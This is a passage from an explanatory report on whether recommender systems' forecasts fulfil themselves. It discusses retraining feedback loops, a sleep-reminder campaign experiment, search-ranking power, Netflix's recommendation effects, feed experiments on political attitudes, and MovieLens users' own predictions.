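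Retraining on users who have grown bored with a song can make the forecast understate how many would otherwise want it. Suppose 60 percent of listeners would play a song if the service left it alone, but the service plays it more often when its forecast is higher, and at a forecast of p only a share of 0.6 − 0.5p still want it. Starting from a correct 60 percent, the forecasts run 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25 percent, and eventually settle at 40. In the film example, retraining also settled at 40 percent, although the uninfluenced share was 20. A stable forecast can therefore be higher or lower than the uninfluenced share, and its stability doesn't show which.

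Users can also deliberately resist influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), people who cut back their use when their opinions drift can stay close to their original views. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) assumes that users choose from their recommendations according to fixed preferences. Most of them get little from extreme content and skip it, so the system can learn to show it less.

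Whether the loop escalates, settles or corrects itself therefore depends largely on each model's assumptions about people. To find out which assumption is closest to the truth, researchers need to change what real users see and track both the users and the recommender for weeks.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing, so 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the reminders' ranking scores for these users until one appeared in their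 feed. This changed at most about one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed.

Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 people from each group. About 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group used the app 2.18 percent more than the control group overall and 14.75 percent more between 1 and 5 a.m. The researchers estimate that people who got a reminder only because of the campaign nearly doubled their late-night use.

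The effects outlasted the campaign. In a separate week-by-week analysis, the increase in late-night use fell from 13.8 percent in the campaign week to 6.9 percent a week later and 3.6 percent after eight weeks. Total use stayed nearly 1 percent higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, as expected if the boost worked as planned.

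Luo and colleagues explain this by a mistaken belief in the recommender. Suppose that celebrity videos would ideally make up 30 percent of somebody's feed, but the system puts the figure at 10 percent. It rarely shows such videos, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. If the company changes its recommendations only when the evidence is strong enough, the mistake can last indefinitely. In their model, the system updates only if

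ω × |θ − m₀| > Δ

where θ is the true taste, m₀ is the system's belief, ω is the weight of the new evidence and Δ is the smallest revision worth making. With Δ at 0.05 and ordinary evidence given a weight of 0.1, the revision would be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so nothing changes. If the campaign's evidence has a weight of 0.5, the revision is 0.1, and the system raises its figure to 20 percent. The researchers call the campaign "forced exploration", because it made the system show videos that it would otherwise have held back.

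If they are right, the recommender's predictions had looked consistent with its own log while underestimating what people wanted. A self-fulfilling forecast of a hit errs in the opposite direction.

### Did the campaign reveal a taste or create one?

Another explanation is that people had no unmet demand for celebrity videos until the campaign created it. The model can't be used to test which explanation is right, because it assumes that θ is fixed. Luo and colleagues try to tell which is right by examining how the feed changed across 38 categories of content.

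The researchers first measured how closely each category was associated with celebrity entertainment in users' feeds before the campaign. The closer the association, the more recommendations the category gained afterwards. The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, but no more clearly in those close to celebrity entertainment. They argue that if the reminders had worked like advertisements, people would have become especially keen to play related videos. Instead, the system changed what it recommended, and people responded somewhat better to nearly everything.

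This is good evidence that the recommender changed its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the taste existed before the campaign. If the campaign had created a taste for celebrity videos, the system would have learned it from people's reactions and promoted the same related categories. The measure of closeness also comes from feeds that the system put together. The test is mainly evidence against a direct advertising effect that changed people but not the recommender.

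A taste for celebrities, whether long-held or newly acquired, also does not explain well which categories gained most. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.5 percent of its usual level during the campaign, but by only 0.6 percent over the next eight weeks. Games gained about 3.9 percent in both periods, and anime and astrology also gained more than celebrity entertainment. Music's share fell, although 11 of the 28 celebrities were singers, and the share for film and television hardly changed.

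Time of day may explain part of this. Games, anime and astrology could be what people watch at 2 a.m., while news, farming, cars and parenting, which all lost share, may be more popular in the daytime. The platform's ranking uses the time of day, so a group that stays up later could get a different mix without any new discovery about its tastes. Luo and colleagues argue against habit as an explanation because habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but a habit of staying up later could do both.

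They also divided users by how many celebrity videos the system had shown them before. They expected the largest changes in the middle, where the system had some evidence of interest but wasn't sure. The estimated increases in celebrity content were largest there, at 1.1 and 1.7 percent, compared with roughly zero for users who had seen the most and 0.6 percent for those who had seen the least. But these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

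Two other facts make it less likely that people acquired a new taste. One video of under 30 seconds seems too little to give someone a lasting new interest, especially a video asking them to go to bed. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same, so people probably hadn't just grown fonder of the platform. But the recommender kept changing the feed after the reminder, and weeks of different videos could have built a new taste. The effect also faded, which is some evidence against the idea that the system had permanently corrected a mistake about a fixed taste. It may have faded partly because the recommender also learns from users collectively, so some of the correction could have reached the control group.

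The experiment is strong evidence that a small change in what people see can alter behaviour and recommendations for weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the system had misjudged a taste people already had, though that is plausible. A better test would measure people's interest in celebrity videos before the campaign, then give both groups the same feed afterwards to see whether their choices converge.

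### Signs of a closed loop in the logs

The simplest check is to find out where the training data came from. If the system arranged nearly every screen on which people made the logged choices, each new model learns mostly from the effects of older ones. An assessor can see this only if the company recorded what it displayed as well as what people chose. Chaney and colleagues recommend recording both as a minimum.

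The assessor can then run the company's old models and its current one on the same people and items. In the film example, the forecasts moved further from the first model's with each retraining, while their error on each new log shrank. Changing tastes could also cause this pattern, so it is a stronger sign of the service's influence when the forecasts moved most for the items that the service promoted most.

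The range of recommendations also helps show what retraining has done. In simulations by Mansoury and colleagues, the average popularity of recommended films rose from round to round, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. If the range is shrinking and people's histories are becoming more alike while their ratings stay flat, the system is probably narrowing their choices without serving them better.

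Another sign is a category that has had a low forecast for years and that the system has hardly ever shown. If people keep liking high-scoring items more than predicted and low-scoring items less, even after retraining, the forecasts are too cautious in both directions. People's tastes may then be moving with the scores, as Kalimeris and colleagues assume, but ordinary engineering choices that keep forecasts away from 0 and 1 can produce the same pattern.

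Comparisons between models on old logs need similar care because, as Chaney and colleagues point out, they favour models that resemble the one running when the company collected the data. MovieLens, for example, recommends films by comparing users' ratings, so tests on its public data probably favour other systems that work the same way. If a new model scores higher than others on the company's log, the assessor should ask how closely it resembles the old one.

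Events that briefly change what people see, such as a fault, a holiday promotion or a campaign like the sleep reminders, can be as useful as planned experiments. If the forecasts return to their old values once the disturbance ends, they probably didn't depend much on what the system had been showing. If they stay at a new level, either the system had been missing something or the disturbance changed people's tastes. In both cases, the system's earlier record was a poor guide to what people would choose from a different screen.

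## Measure how much the forecast moves choices

A fault or a holiday promotion changes what people see by accident. A company can also make such changes on purpose. If it lets chance decide who gets them, it can measure how much its forecasts move choices. The procedure has four steps:

1. Log every forecast before anyone acts on it, together with the data behind it and what the screen then showed.
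2. Vary some forecasts or displays at random, and log the probability of each variation.
3. Compare what people in the different groups chose, counting everyone in the group that chance put them in.
4. Estimate the effect and its margin of error.

Suppose a music service forecasts that each of 2,000 listeners will play a certain mix this evening. It puts the mix at the top of the screen for 1,000 randomly chosen listeners and shows the other 1,000 last week's home screen. If 300 people in the first group and 180 in the second play the mix, acting on the forecast raised the share who played it by 12 percentage points, give or take about 4. The forecast was right for 30 percent of the first group, but 12 of those 30 points came from the service's influence. Subtracting them gives an accuracy of 18 percent on uninfluenced choices.

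In a test that lasts several weeks, some listeners stop opening the app. The third step rules out dropping them from the analysis, because the display may have affected who stayed. If it did, the remaining groups differ in more than what they saw.

Detecting a forecast's effect on a rare choice takes large groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 percent in the share of people who make the choice, a company needs about 1,100 people in each group. For a rise from 2 to 2.2 percent, it needs about 81,000 in each. A small test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts have none.

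A company can randomise each display separately, so that Ana sees the mix at the top on some evenings and not on others. Or it can keep a holdout group, people for whom it doesn't act on the forecasts for weeks or months. The first method is cheaper and quickly measures the effect on single choices, but only the second can detect influence that builds up over time.

### Why logs alone usually fail

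Experiments make the service worse for some users, so a company may prefer to use the logs it already has. Comparing people who got high and low forecasts doesn't isolate the forecast's effect, because people with high forecasts for electronic music probably like it more anyway. Most models also give the same forecast to everyone with the same features, meaning the data about them that the model uses, so the company can't compare people who share features but got different forecasts. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that if the forecast is a continuous, deterministic function of people's features, logs can't in general separate its effect from theirs.

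In the invented data below, each row stands for a large group of listeners.

| How the service forecasts | Hours of electronic music last month | Plays forecast | Average plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule: hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Straight rule: hours | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Straight rule: hours | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Random variation | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Random variation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random variation | 4 | 6 | 5 |
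| Curved rule: hours² ÷ 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Curved rule: hours² ÷ 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Curved rule: hours² ÷ 4 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

Under the straight rule, the forecasts are perfectly accurate on average. This could be because each hour of past listening reflects a taste that leads to one more play, and the forecasts have no effect. It could also be because listeners play exactly as much as the service forecasts, and their past listening doesn't otherwise matter. Any mixture of the two fits just as well.

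The forecast varies at random across three groups with the same past listening, so only the forecast can explain why they differ. Raising the forecast by 2 plays adds 1 actual play, so each forecast play adds half a play, and the other half must come from taste.

In the notation of Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, the quantity to learn is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome Y for people with features x if somebody sets their forecast to ŷ. With a fixed rule, the log contains only one forecast for each x. For example, it has no people with 4 hours of past listening and a forecast of 2.

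The paper identifies three conditions under which logs are enough. One is that the old forecasts contained some randomness, perhaps because the company added noise to protect privacy. The company can then use the log to predict what would happen under a new model, as long as the old model could have given each person the new model's forecast. If the noise changes forecasts only slightly, the log supports conclusions only about models similar to the old one.

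A second condition is that the forecasting model is more complex than the real relationship between features and behaviour, as with the curved rule in the table. If past listening and the forecast each have a straight-line effect on plays, the only solution that fits all three rows is half a play per hour and half a play per forecast play. But we can't check from the log whether the effects are straight lines. If taste had a curved effect, adding hours ÷ 2 + hours² ÷ 8 plays, listeners would behave in exactly the same way even if the forecast had no influence.

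The third condition applies when forecasts take only a few values. Suppose the service promotes electronic music to everyone with more than 5 hours of past listening. People with 4.9 and 5.1 hours are nearly alike, so a jump in plays at the cutoff is probably due to the promotion. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite its use to measure how much an advert's position affects clicks. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, an analyst has to assume that the promotion adds the same number of plays whatever a person's taste.

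Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested these ideas on US census income data with simulated forecast effects added. They trained models on data from one forecasting rule and scored them on data from another. Giving a model the old forecasts as an extra input improved its predictions under the new rule when any of the conditions held, but worsened them when none did. Models without this input did worse the more strongly forecasts affected outcomes.

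All three conditions require the company to have saved its forecasts. The paper also assumes that forecasts change only the outcome, not people's features. For a recommender, this assumption holds at best over short periods, because what people play this month becomes a feature next month.

### Performative power and the search experiment

An experiment measures the effect of one change to an algorithm. Performative power, introduced earlier, is the largest average effect of any change under consideration:

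PP = max over c of (1/n) Σ E|z(u) − z_c(u)|

Here z(u) is what person u does under the current algorithm, and z_c(u) is what the same person would do if the firm made change c. For each change, the formula averages the size of the difference over all n people, then takes the largest of these averages (strictly, the supremum, because there may be no largest one). The investigator decides which changes and which behaviour to include, so a figure for performative power is hard to interpret without knowing both.

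One experiment gives a lower bound on how much a firm can move people's choices, for two reasons. First, the largest effect among all the changes the firm could make is at least as large as the effect of the one tested. Second, a simple comparison of averages lets opposite responses cancel. If a change makes 30 percent of people click a link they would have ignored and 20 percent ignore a link they would have clicked, clicks rise by only 10 points although half the people changed what they did. The argument also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's behaviour. Otherwise, an effect found by treating a few people might not appear when the firm treats everyone.

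In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a lower bound for web search without help from the search companies. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. For each query, it randomly showed either the normal page or one of several altered ones. From September 2023 to January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, almost all on Google.

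The top result normally got 43 percent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 percent. Swapping it with the third result reduced its share by 27 percentage points. So if the behaviour being measured is clicking on Google's top result, Google's performative power over these searches is at least 0.27. The European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom in its 2017 decision to fine Google for favouring its own shopping service.

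Adverts and shopping boxes added to the effect of position. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, the researchers compared a page without adverts or boxes with one that had them and placed the usual top result one position lower. That result got 66 percent fewer clicks on the second page. These searches accounted for only 3.2 percent of the clicks, so the figure doesn't describe search in general.

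Whichever result came first in the experiment got the most clicks on average, so a forecast that people will mostly choose the top result tends to come true under any of these orders. But Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than its second or third choice did there. This is some evidence that Google had learned something about what people were looking for, even though the order of results also influenced their choices.

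The numbers may not apply to everyone. The researchers recruited people they knew or could contact by email, and the Bing sample had only about 600 searches. They also kept the changes small, because large ones can make search results noticeably worse. The Commission had to stop its own Bing experiment after a week for that reason. Moving the top result to fiftieth place would presumably have had a larger effect, so the measured power is a conservative estimate.

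### What Netflix's recommendations change

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate users' tastes from the influence of recommendations. They used 35 days of logs from early 2025, covering about 2 million Netflix users in the United States and roughly 7,000 titles. The logs included some random variation because Netflix's recommender sometimes varies what it shows to collect more data about users. They assumed that what appeared on the screen was random among users and titles for which the recommender had the same information.

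Their model gives each title a value for each user on each day:

value = match with the user's taste + recommendation bonus + random noise

The model estimates taste from the user's viewing history. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears, such as the large billboard at the top or the first 25 titles. If v is a title's value without the noise, the probability that the user watches it is

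exp(v) / (1 + the sum of exp(v) over all titles)

The 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day.

To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, it showed one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and others less often. The researchers then calculated what share of the lost viewing moved to each of the other titles. For example, if the titles shown less often lost 100 viewings in total and another title gained 30, that title's share was 30 percent. The model predicted these shares fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, although the researchers had fitted it only to users outside the eight groups.

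They then used the model to simulate other recommenders. Engagement, which they define as the probability that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 16 percent with random recommendations and by 12 percent if everyone got the most popular titles. It would fall by 4 percent with matrix factorisation, an older method that describes users and titles by lists of numbers. The real losses could be larger, because they assumed users would trust a worse recommender as much as the current one.

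The 16 percent figure may understate the share of predicted choices that Netflix's forecasts cause. A user who watches a different film because of a recommendation counts as equally engaged. With random recommendations, people would also still see suggestions, and they could search or continue a series they had started. What people watch would change more than whether they watch. With popularity-based recommendations, a standard measure of how far viewing concentrates on a few titles would rise by 42.5 percent.

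The simulations also extrapolate well beyond the experiment, in which Netflix changed how often it showed certain categories by about as much as in its routine tests. Replacing every recommendation with a random one is a far larger change.

### Why targeting is neither pure knowledge nor pure influence

The most useful result for judging accuracy comes from Zielnicki and colleagues, who compare the users to whom Netflix recommends a title with users in general. They find that showing a title to an average user about triples the chance of viewing, and that the users Netflix targets are much more likely still to watch it. Selection accounts for 51.3 percent of the difference between targeted users who get the recommendation and average users who don't, targeting for 41.9 percent and exposure for 6.8 percent.

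To see what these terms mean, suppose that 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation. The percentages then imply roughly the following numbers:

| Users | Viewers per 1,000 without the recommendation | Viewers per 1,000 with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Targeted | 16 | 30 | 14 |

The total difference is 30 − 1 = 29. Selection accounts for 16 − 1 = 15 of it, because targeted users were more likely to watch the title anyway. Exposure accounts for 2, the average increase across all users. Targeting accounts for the remaining 14 − 2 = 12, the additional increase among the users Netflix picked.

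Targeting is what Netflix gains by knowing whose choices it can change. This gain would disappear if Netflix picked users at random, or if it picked the same users but didn't recommend the title to them, so it depends on both knowledge and influence.

This result depends on the model's design, which gives every user the same bonus for a given title in a given place, so the model doesn't measure whether some people are more suggestible than others. Targeted users respond more because the same bonus has a larger effect on somebody who is already interested. For example, a bonus that triples the odds of watching raises a 0.1 percent probability to 0.3 percent and a 10 percent probability to 25 percent. Actual users who like a genre may already know its titles and need no recommendation, which would make the effect of targeting smaller.

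Which parts to add together depends on the question. Zielnicki and colleagues add selection to targeting and attribute 93 percent of the difference to the recommender's ability to find the right users. That is a reasonable measure of how useful the recommender's knowledge is to Netflix. An assessor who wants to know what people would have watched anyway should instead add targeting to exposure, because both require the recommendation. Together they make up 48.7 percent of the difference. In the example, 14 of the 30 viewings would not have happened that day without the recommendation. In the MovieLens experiment, the corresponding share was more than 60 percent.

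Even selection may include some earlier influence, because the model infers taste from a viewing history that Netflix's recommendations helped to shape.

Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and have a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The company therefore had an interest in finding that its recommender succeeds more through good targeting than through exposure. Outsiders would find the study hard to repeat without Netflix's data. But the company's interest doesn't explain the result that nearly half of the difference depends on influence, because that result gives less support to the claim that Netflix simply knows what people want.

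### Whether feeds also change attitudes

A forecast that changes what someone chooses tonight may or may not change what they want next month. Researchers who have looked for lasting effects of recommendations on political attitudes, for example, have often found none. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

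Experiments on video recommendations have found similar results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and showed some people more partisan recommendations than others. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the more partisan recommendations had little effect on attitudes. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments are good evidence that one session of partisan videos has little effect on attitudes, but much weaker evidence about the effect of watching them for years.

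An experiment on X suggests that some tests may find no effect because they switch an algorithm off rather than on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly an eighth of the typical spread of opinion. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

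Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. People keep following such accounts after they leave the algorithmic feed, so switching it off doesn't undo its effect. Users who started on the chronological feed may also differ in other ways from those who started on the algorithmic one, because only about a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before the study. Still, a null result from switching a recommender off doesn't prove that it never influenced anyone.

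Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such deeper political identities may need much longer than a several-week experiment to shift.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran for longer, using a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. An extension lets outside researchers capture a feed, reorder it and insert survey questions without the platform's cooperation (*Reranking Social Media Feeds*, 2024). The 9,386 participants got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, most of which promoted posts meant to bridge political divides.

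On average, the alternatives reduced a measure of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. They found no effects on well-being or knowledge of the news.

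These small effects may understate what the platforms could do. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds. The researchers also expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because users influence each other and people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. But the number of survey responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 in the last wave. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, but those who stayed may not be typical users.

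These results don't contradict the large effects on clicks in the search experiment, because it is much easier to change which link somebody clicks than what they think of a political party. An assessor testing a claim about choices should measure choices, and use studies of attitudes only as a rough guide to how quickly underlying preferences might change.

### What each design costs and misses

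| Design | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs | Storing every forecast | The effect itself, unless one of the three conditions holds |
| Small random changes to forecasts | Slightly worse recommendations | Effects of forecasts far from the current ones |
| Random displays | Some poor screens, which people may notice | Changes in taste that affect every display alike |
| Holdout group | Months of worse service for some people | Influence from before the test |
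| Browser extension | Recruiting volunteers and keeping them | Phone apps, and people who don't volunteer |
| Choice model | A great deal of data, and an experiment to check it | Any influence that the model leaves out |

Slow changes in taste are the hardest to detect. Suppose that in January Ana plays electronic music on 20 percent of the evenings when the service puts it first and on 5 percent of the others. By December, the figures are 40 and 25 percent. A company that randomises the display each evening will find an effect of 15 points in both months and may conclude that its influence hasn't changed. But Ana has become five times as likely to play electronic music when the service doesn't put it first, perhaps because the service put it first on so many earlier evenings. The experiment can't detect any such effect, because it compares Ana's evenings with each other, and her taste has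 changed on all of them.

To find out whether the service caused the change, the company needs similar people who spent the year without its forecasts. It should choose them from new subscribers, because the service may already have shaped the tastes of long-standing users. After a year, it can show both groups the same screen and see whether their choices differ.

Companies have good reasons to avoid such tests. A year of worse recommendations makes the service less useful to the people in the holdout group, and some of them will cancel. If those who cancel are mainly people who depend on recommendations to find anything they like, the people who remain are no longer comparable with the other group. The company can survey those who left, though many won't answer.

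A holdout group isn't completely free of the service's influence either. Its members may hear about songs from friends who get recommendations, or see a popularity chart that reflects what the service promoted to everyone else. Both groups' tastes then move in the same direction, so the difference between them understates how much the service has changed what people like.

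## Test the system on choices it could not influence

A company that runs an influence experiment can also score its forecasts on the control group. In the earlier example of a mix forecast for 2,000 listeners, the control group's hit rate was 18 percent, and the assessor can use that figure without assuming anything about who follows forecasts. But one hit rate for one mix shows little about whether the service can tell which music suits which listener. Testing that requires private forecasts for many people and many items.

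### How to run the test

1. Freeze the model, and store its forecasts in a dated file that no other software reads.
2. Decide what people see by a rule that doesn't use the forecasts.
3. Let people choose, and collect their ratings too if the claim is about enjoyment.
4. Compare the forecasts with what people did, and see whether simpler forecasts would have done as well.

Two simple forecasts are especially useful in the last step: the item's popularity and people's own predictions of what they will choose. People's own predictions matter because a company that says its system knows what people want usually implies that it knows more than they could have said if asked. But asking people about an item draws their attention to it. In the 2021 MovieLens experiment, including a film in a survey slightly raised the chance that a user would watch it. To avoid this effect, the company can ask a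 random half of its users and score the system's choice forecasts on the other half.

Hiding the forecast isn't enough, because an item's place on the screen reveals much the same information. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* describes a row on the site's home page, just below the usual top picks, that asks users about films they haven't seen. For the average user, 9.5 percent of the films they stated an expectation about also appeared among the site's recommendations at some point. An older model still in use can also reveal a new model's forecasts if the two agree.

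The experiment by Aridor and colleagues is a better template because it had a control group of films that the site rated highly but didn't promote. These withheld films make good test items because the site would probably have recommended them otherwise. Users who came across one elsewhere on the site could still see its predicted rating, so a strict test would hide that number as well. The test would also need to be large, because at the 1.2 percent viewing rate reported earlier for withheld films, a company needs about 25,000 private forecasts to collect 300 viewings.

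### Why the test should use items the system ranks highly

Suppose a music service can predict which half of its catalogue Ana would dislike, but cannot predict her preferences within either half. If an engineer picks two albums at random and has the service predict which one she would prefer, it will be right about 75 percent of the time, because it is always right when the albums come from different halves and right half the time when they come from the same one. But the service only recommends albums from the better half, and its predictions among those are right only 50 percent of the time.

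A test across the whole catalogue therefore gives the system credit for avoiding items that nobody would have shown Ana anyway. The MovieLens questions allow a separate check. Of the eight films in each row, three came at random from a broad pool, four came at random from the hundred films the system ranked highest for that user, and one was a recent release. Sampling from the top hundred, rather than only the top eight, also brings in films that the system ranks highly but the site may not be promoting.

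### People's forecasts against recommenders' forecasts

MovieLens showed users about 3 million of these questions between March 2023 and May 2024. Users ignored 98.8 percent of them, but still stated 26,020 distinct expectations about films they said they hadn't seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared these expectations with recommenders' forecasts. In 551 cases, from 277 users, the user rated the film at least a day later, with a median delay of 58 days. The researchers left out faster ratings because most came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched the film.

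The researchers tested MovieLens's own predicted rating and three recommenders they trained themselves. One used matrix factorisation, another used the user's ratings of similar films, and the third, the stacked model, combined the other forecasts with facts about the film and the user. The training data included up to 33 million ratings, but never the rating that the model had to predict. To measure ordering, the researchers took pairs of films that the same user later rated differently and checked how often each forecast put them in the right order.

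| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own expectation | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

Users also knew things the recommenders had missed. Adding the user's expectation for a film to the stacked model reduced its mean squared error by 26 percent. The user's earlier expectations about other films could not replace this one, so the extra knowledge seems to concern the particular film. It could come from a trailer, a friend's opinion or a fondness for the director that the user's ratings don't reveal.

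Most of the films, 445 of the 551, came from the system's top hundred. Among these, users put 70 percent of pairs in the right order and MovieLens 56 percent. The correlation between MovieLens's predictions and the later ratings was 0.21, compared with 0.54 for the 60 films from the broad pool. Testing MovieLens on the broad pool alone would have made it look much more accurate.

Some of that drop occurs because MovieLens's predictions for the top-hundred films were so close together. Their standard deviation was only 0.44 stars, against 0.99 for users' expectations, so small errors can easily change their order. Picking films by MovieLens's own predictions narrows the range of those predictions more than the range of anyone else's. To compare two recommenders fairly, an assessor should score each on its own top hundred. But the result is still a reasonable test of whether MovieLens can identify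 which of its best candidates a user will like most, which it has to do every time it fills the row of top picks.

### Where the recommenders did as well as people

Users ordered pairs of films correctly more often than the trained recommenders did, by 5 to 8 percentage points, but this lead could easily be due to chance because only 77 users had rated at least two of the films differently. When the rating came 90 days or more after the question, users ordered 56 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 66 percent for matrix factorisation and 73 percent for the similar-films model, although this comparison included only 27 users.

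The gap in correlation is clearer, but it partly measures how well a forecaster knows each person's rating habits. Some people give almost everything four stars, and others seldom go above three. A forecaster who knows how generously each person rates will get a higher correlation across people without knowing which films any of them prefers. Among the 77 users, most of the users' estimated advantage over the stacked model came from predicting their own average rating, and hardly any came from predicting which films they would rate higher. Both parts were small enough to be due to chance. A good recommender may therefore be about as accurate as the person at predicting which of two films that person would like more.

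Recommenders did at least as well as people on old films with many ratings. For 238 of the expectations, the user had already rated the film at least 30 days before claiming not to have seen it. Users' expectations correlated at 0.67 with those old ratings, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorisation, 0.73 for the similar-films model and 0.69 for MovieLens. MovieLens may have used the old rating in its prediction, but the trained recommenders had no access to it. These films had a median of about 19,000 ratings, twice as many as in the main sample, and the users had typically rated about 1,900 films each, four times as many as in the main sample.

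People had a larger advantage among the third of films with the fewest ratings, where the correlation was 0.65 for users and 0.41 for matrix factorisation. An assessor should therefore ask for separate results for new users and obscure items, because a test on long-standing users and famous films will overstate the system's accuracy.

The comparison also depends on how up to date the recommenders are. When Chen and colleagues trained matrix factorisation only on ratings from before the start of the month, its correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.42, because many users had joined during the month. They didn't test recommenders based on deep learning or language models, which might do better than any in the table.

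### Whether MovieLens's predictions fulfilled themselves

MovieLens publicly displayed its predicted ratings throughout the site. Films with a predicted rating of five stars got 3.8 on average, and the correlation between predicted and later ratings was 0.34. The two would have matched almost perfectly if users had simply adopted the displayed numbers, so the correlation counts strongly against the idea that ratings on this site mostly repeat the forecasts.

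The displayed predictions could still have had a moderate effect on ratings. In the joke experiment described earlier, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star of distortion in the displayed forecast. MovieLens's top-hundred predictions had a standard deviation of 0.44 stars, so an effect of that size would add variation to the ratings with a standard deviation of 0.35 × 0.44 = 0.15 stars. The errors that Chen and colleagues report imply that later ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars. If that also holds for the top hundred, anchoring alone would produce a correlation between predictions and ratings of 0.15 / 1.2, or about 0.13.

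That is more than half of the 0.21 they found, so MovieLens may have been even worse at predicting how users would rank these films than its low score suggests. But 0.13 probably overestimates the effect of anchoring, because people in the joke experiment saw the forecast right before rating, and many MovieLens users won't have.

The study doesn't show how much the predictions affected which films people watched, because it includes only films they later rated. In the 2021 experiment, the site's top picks had a large effect on viewing. A recommender can strongly influence what people watch and still predict poorly how much they will enjoy it.

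The trained recommenders are closer to a private test. Chen and colleagues computed these forecasts from old data long after users had rated the films, so no user could have seen them. The forecasts still had correlations of 0.54 to 0.59 with the ratings. Indirect influence could explain a little of that correlation, since the forecasts presumably agree in part with the numbers MovieLens displayed. But matrix factorisation did almost as well, at 0.53, on the 409 films that hadn't appeared in the user's recorded recommendations before the question, so most of its accuracy probably comes from learning people's tastes.

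### Whether stating an expectation changes the rating

A user's own expectation can also be self-fulfilling. Someone who has told the site they expect to give a film four stars may remember the number and stick to it. There is little sign that users copied MovieLens's prediction when they stated their expectations. The two matched to the nearest half star 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent expected by chance.

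If users were repeating their own numbers, the correlation should weaken as they forgot them. It was still 0.69 among ratings made at least 30 days later, and 0.59 among the 92 made after six months or more. Among films that the site hadn't asked the user about in the meantime, it was 0.75.

The 238 films that users had rated beforehand provide a better test, because an expectation can't influence an earlier rating. Users had entered those ratings a median of 4.2 years earlier, and the correlation of 0.67 between expectations and ratings shows that people's expectations contain information about their tastes. However, these users had presumably seen the films and forgotten them, and a faint memory may have made their expectations more accurate.

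The correlation of 0.67 is also less reassuring when compared with the main sample's result for similar films. Most of the 238 films came from the broad pool, where tastes are easier to predict because the films differ more. In the main sample, expectations about films from that pool had a correlation of 0.84 with the later rating. The drop from 0.84 to 0.67 could partly reflect self-fulfilment, but people's tastes may also have changed over four years, and the 0.84 comes from only 60 films.

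### The expectations that nobody could check

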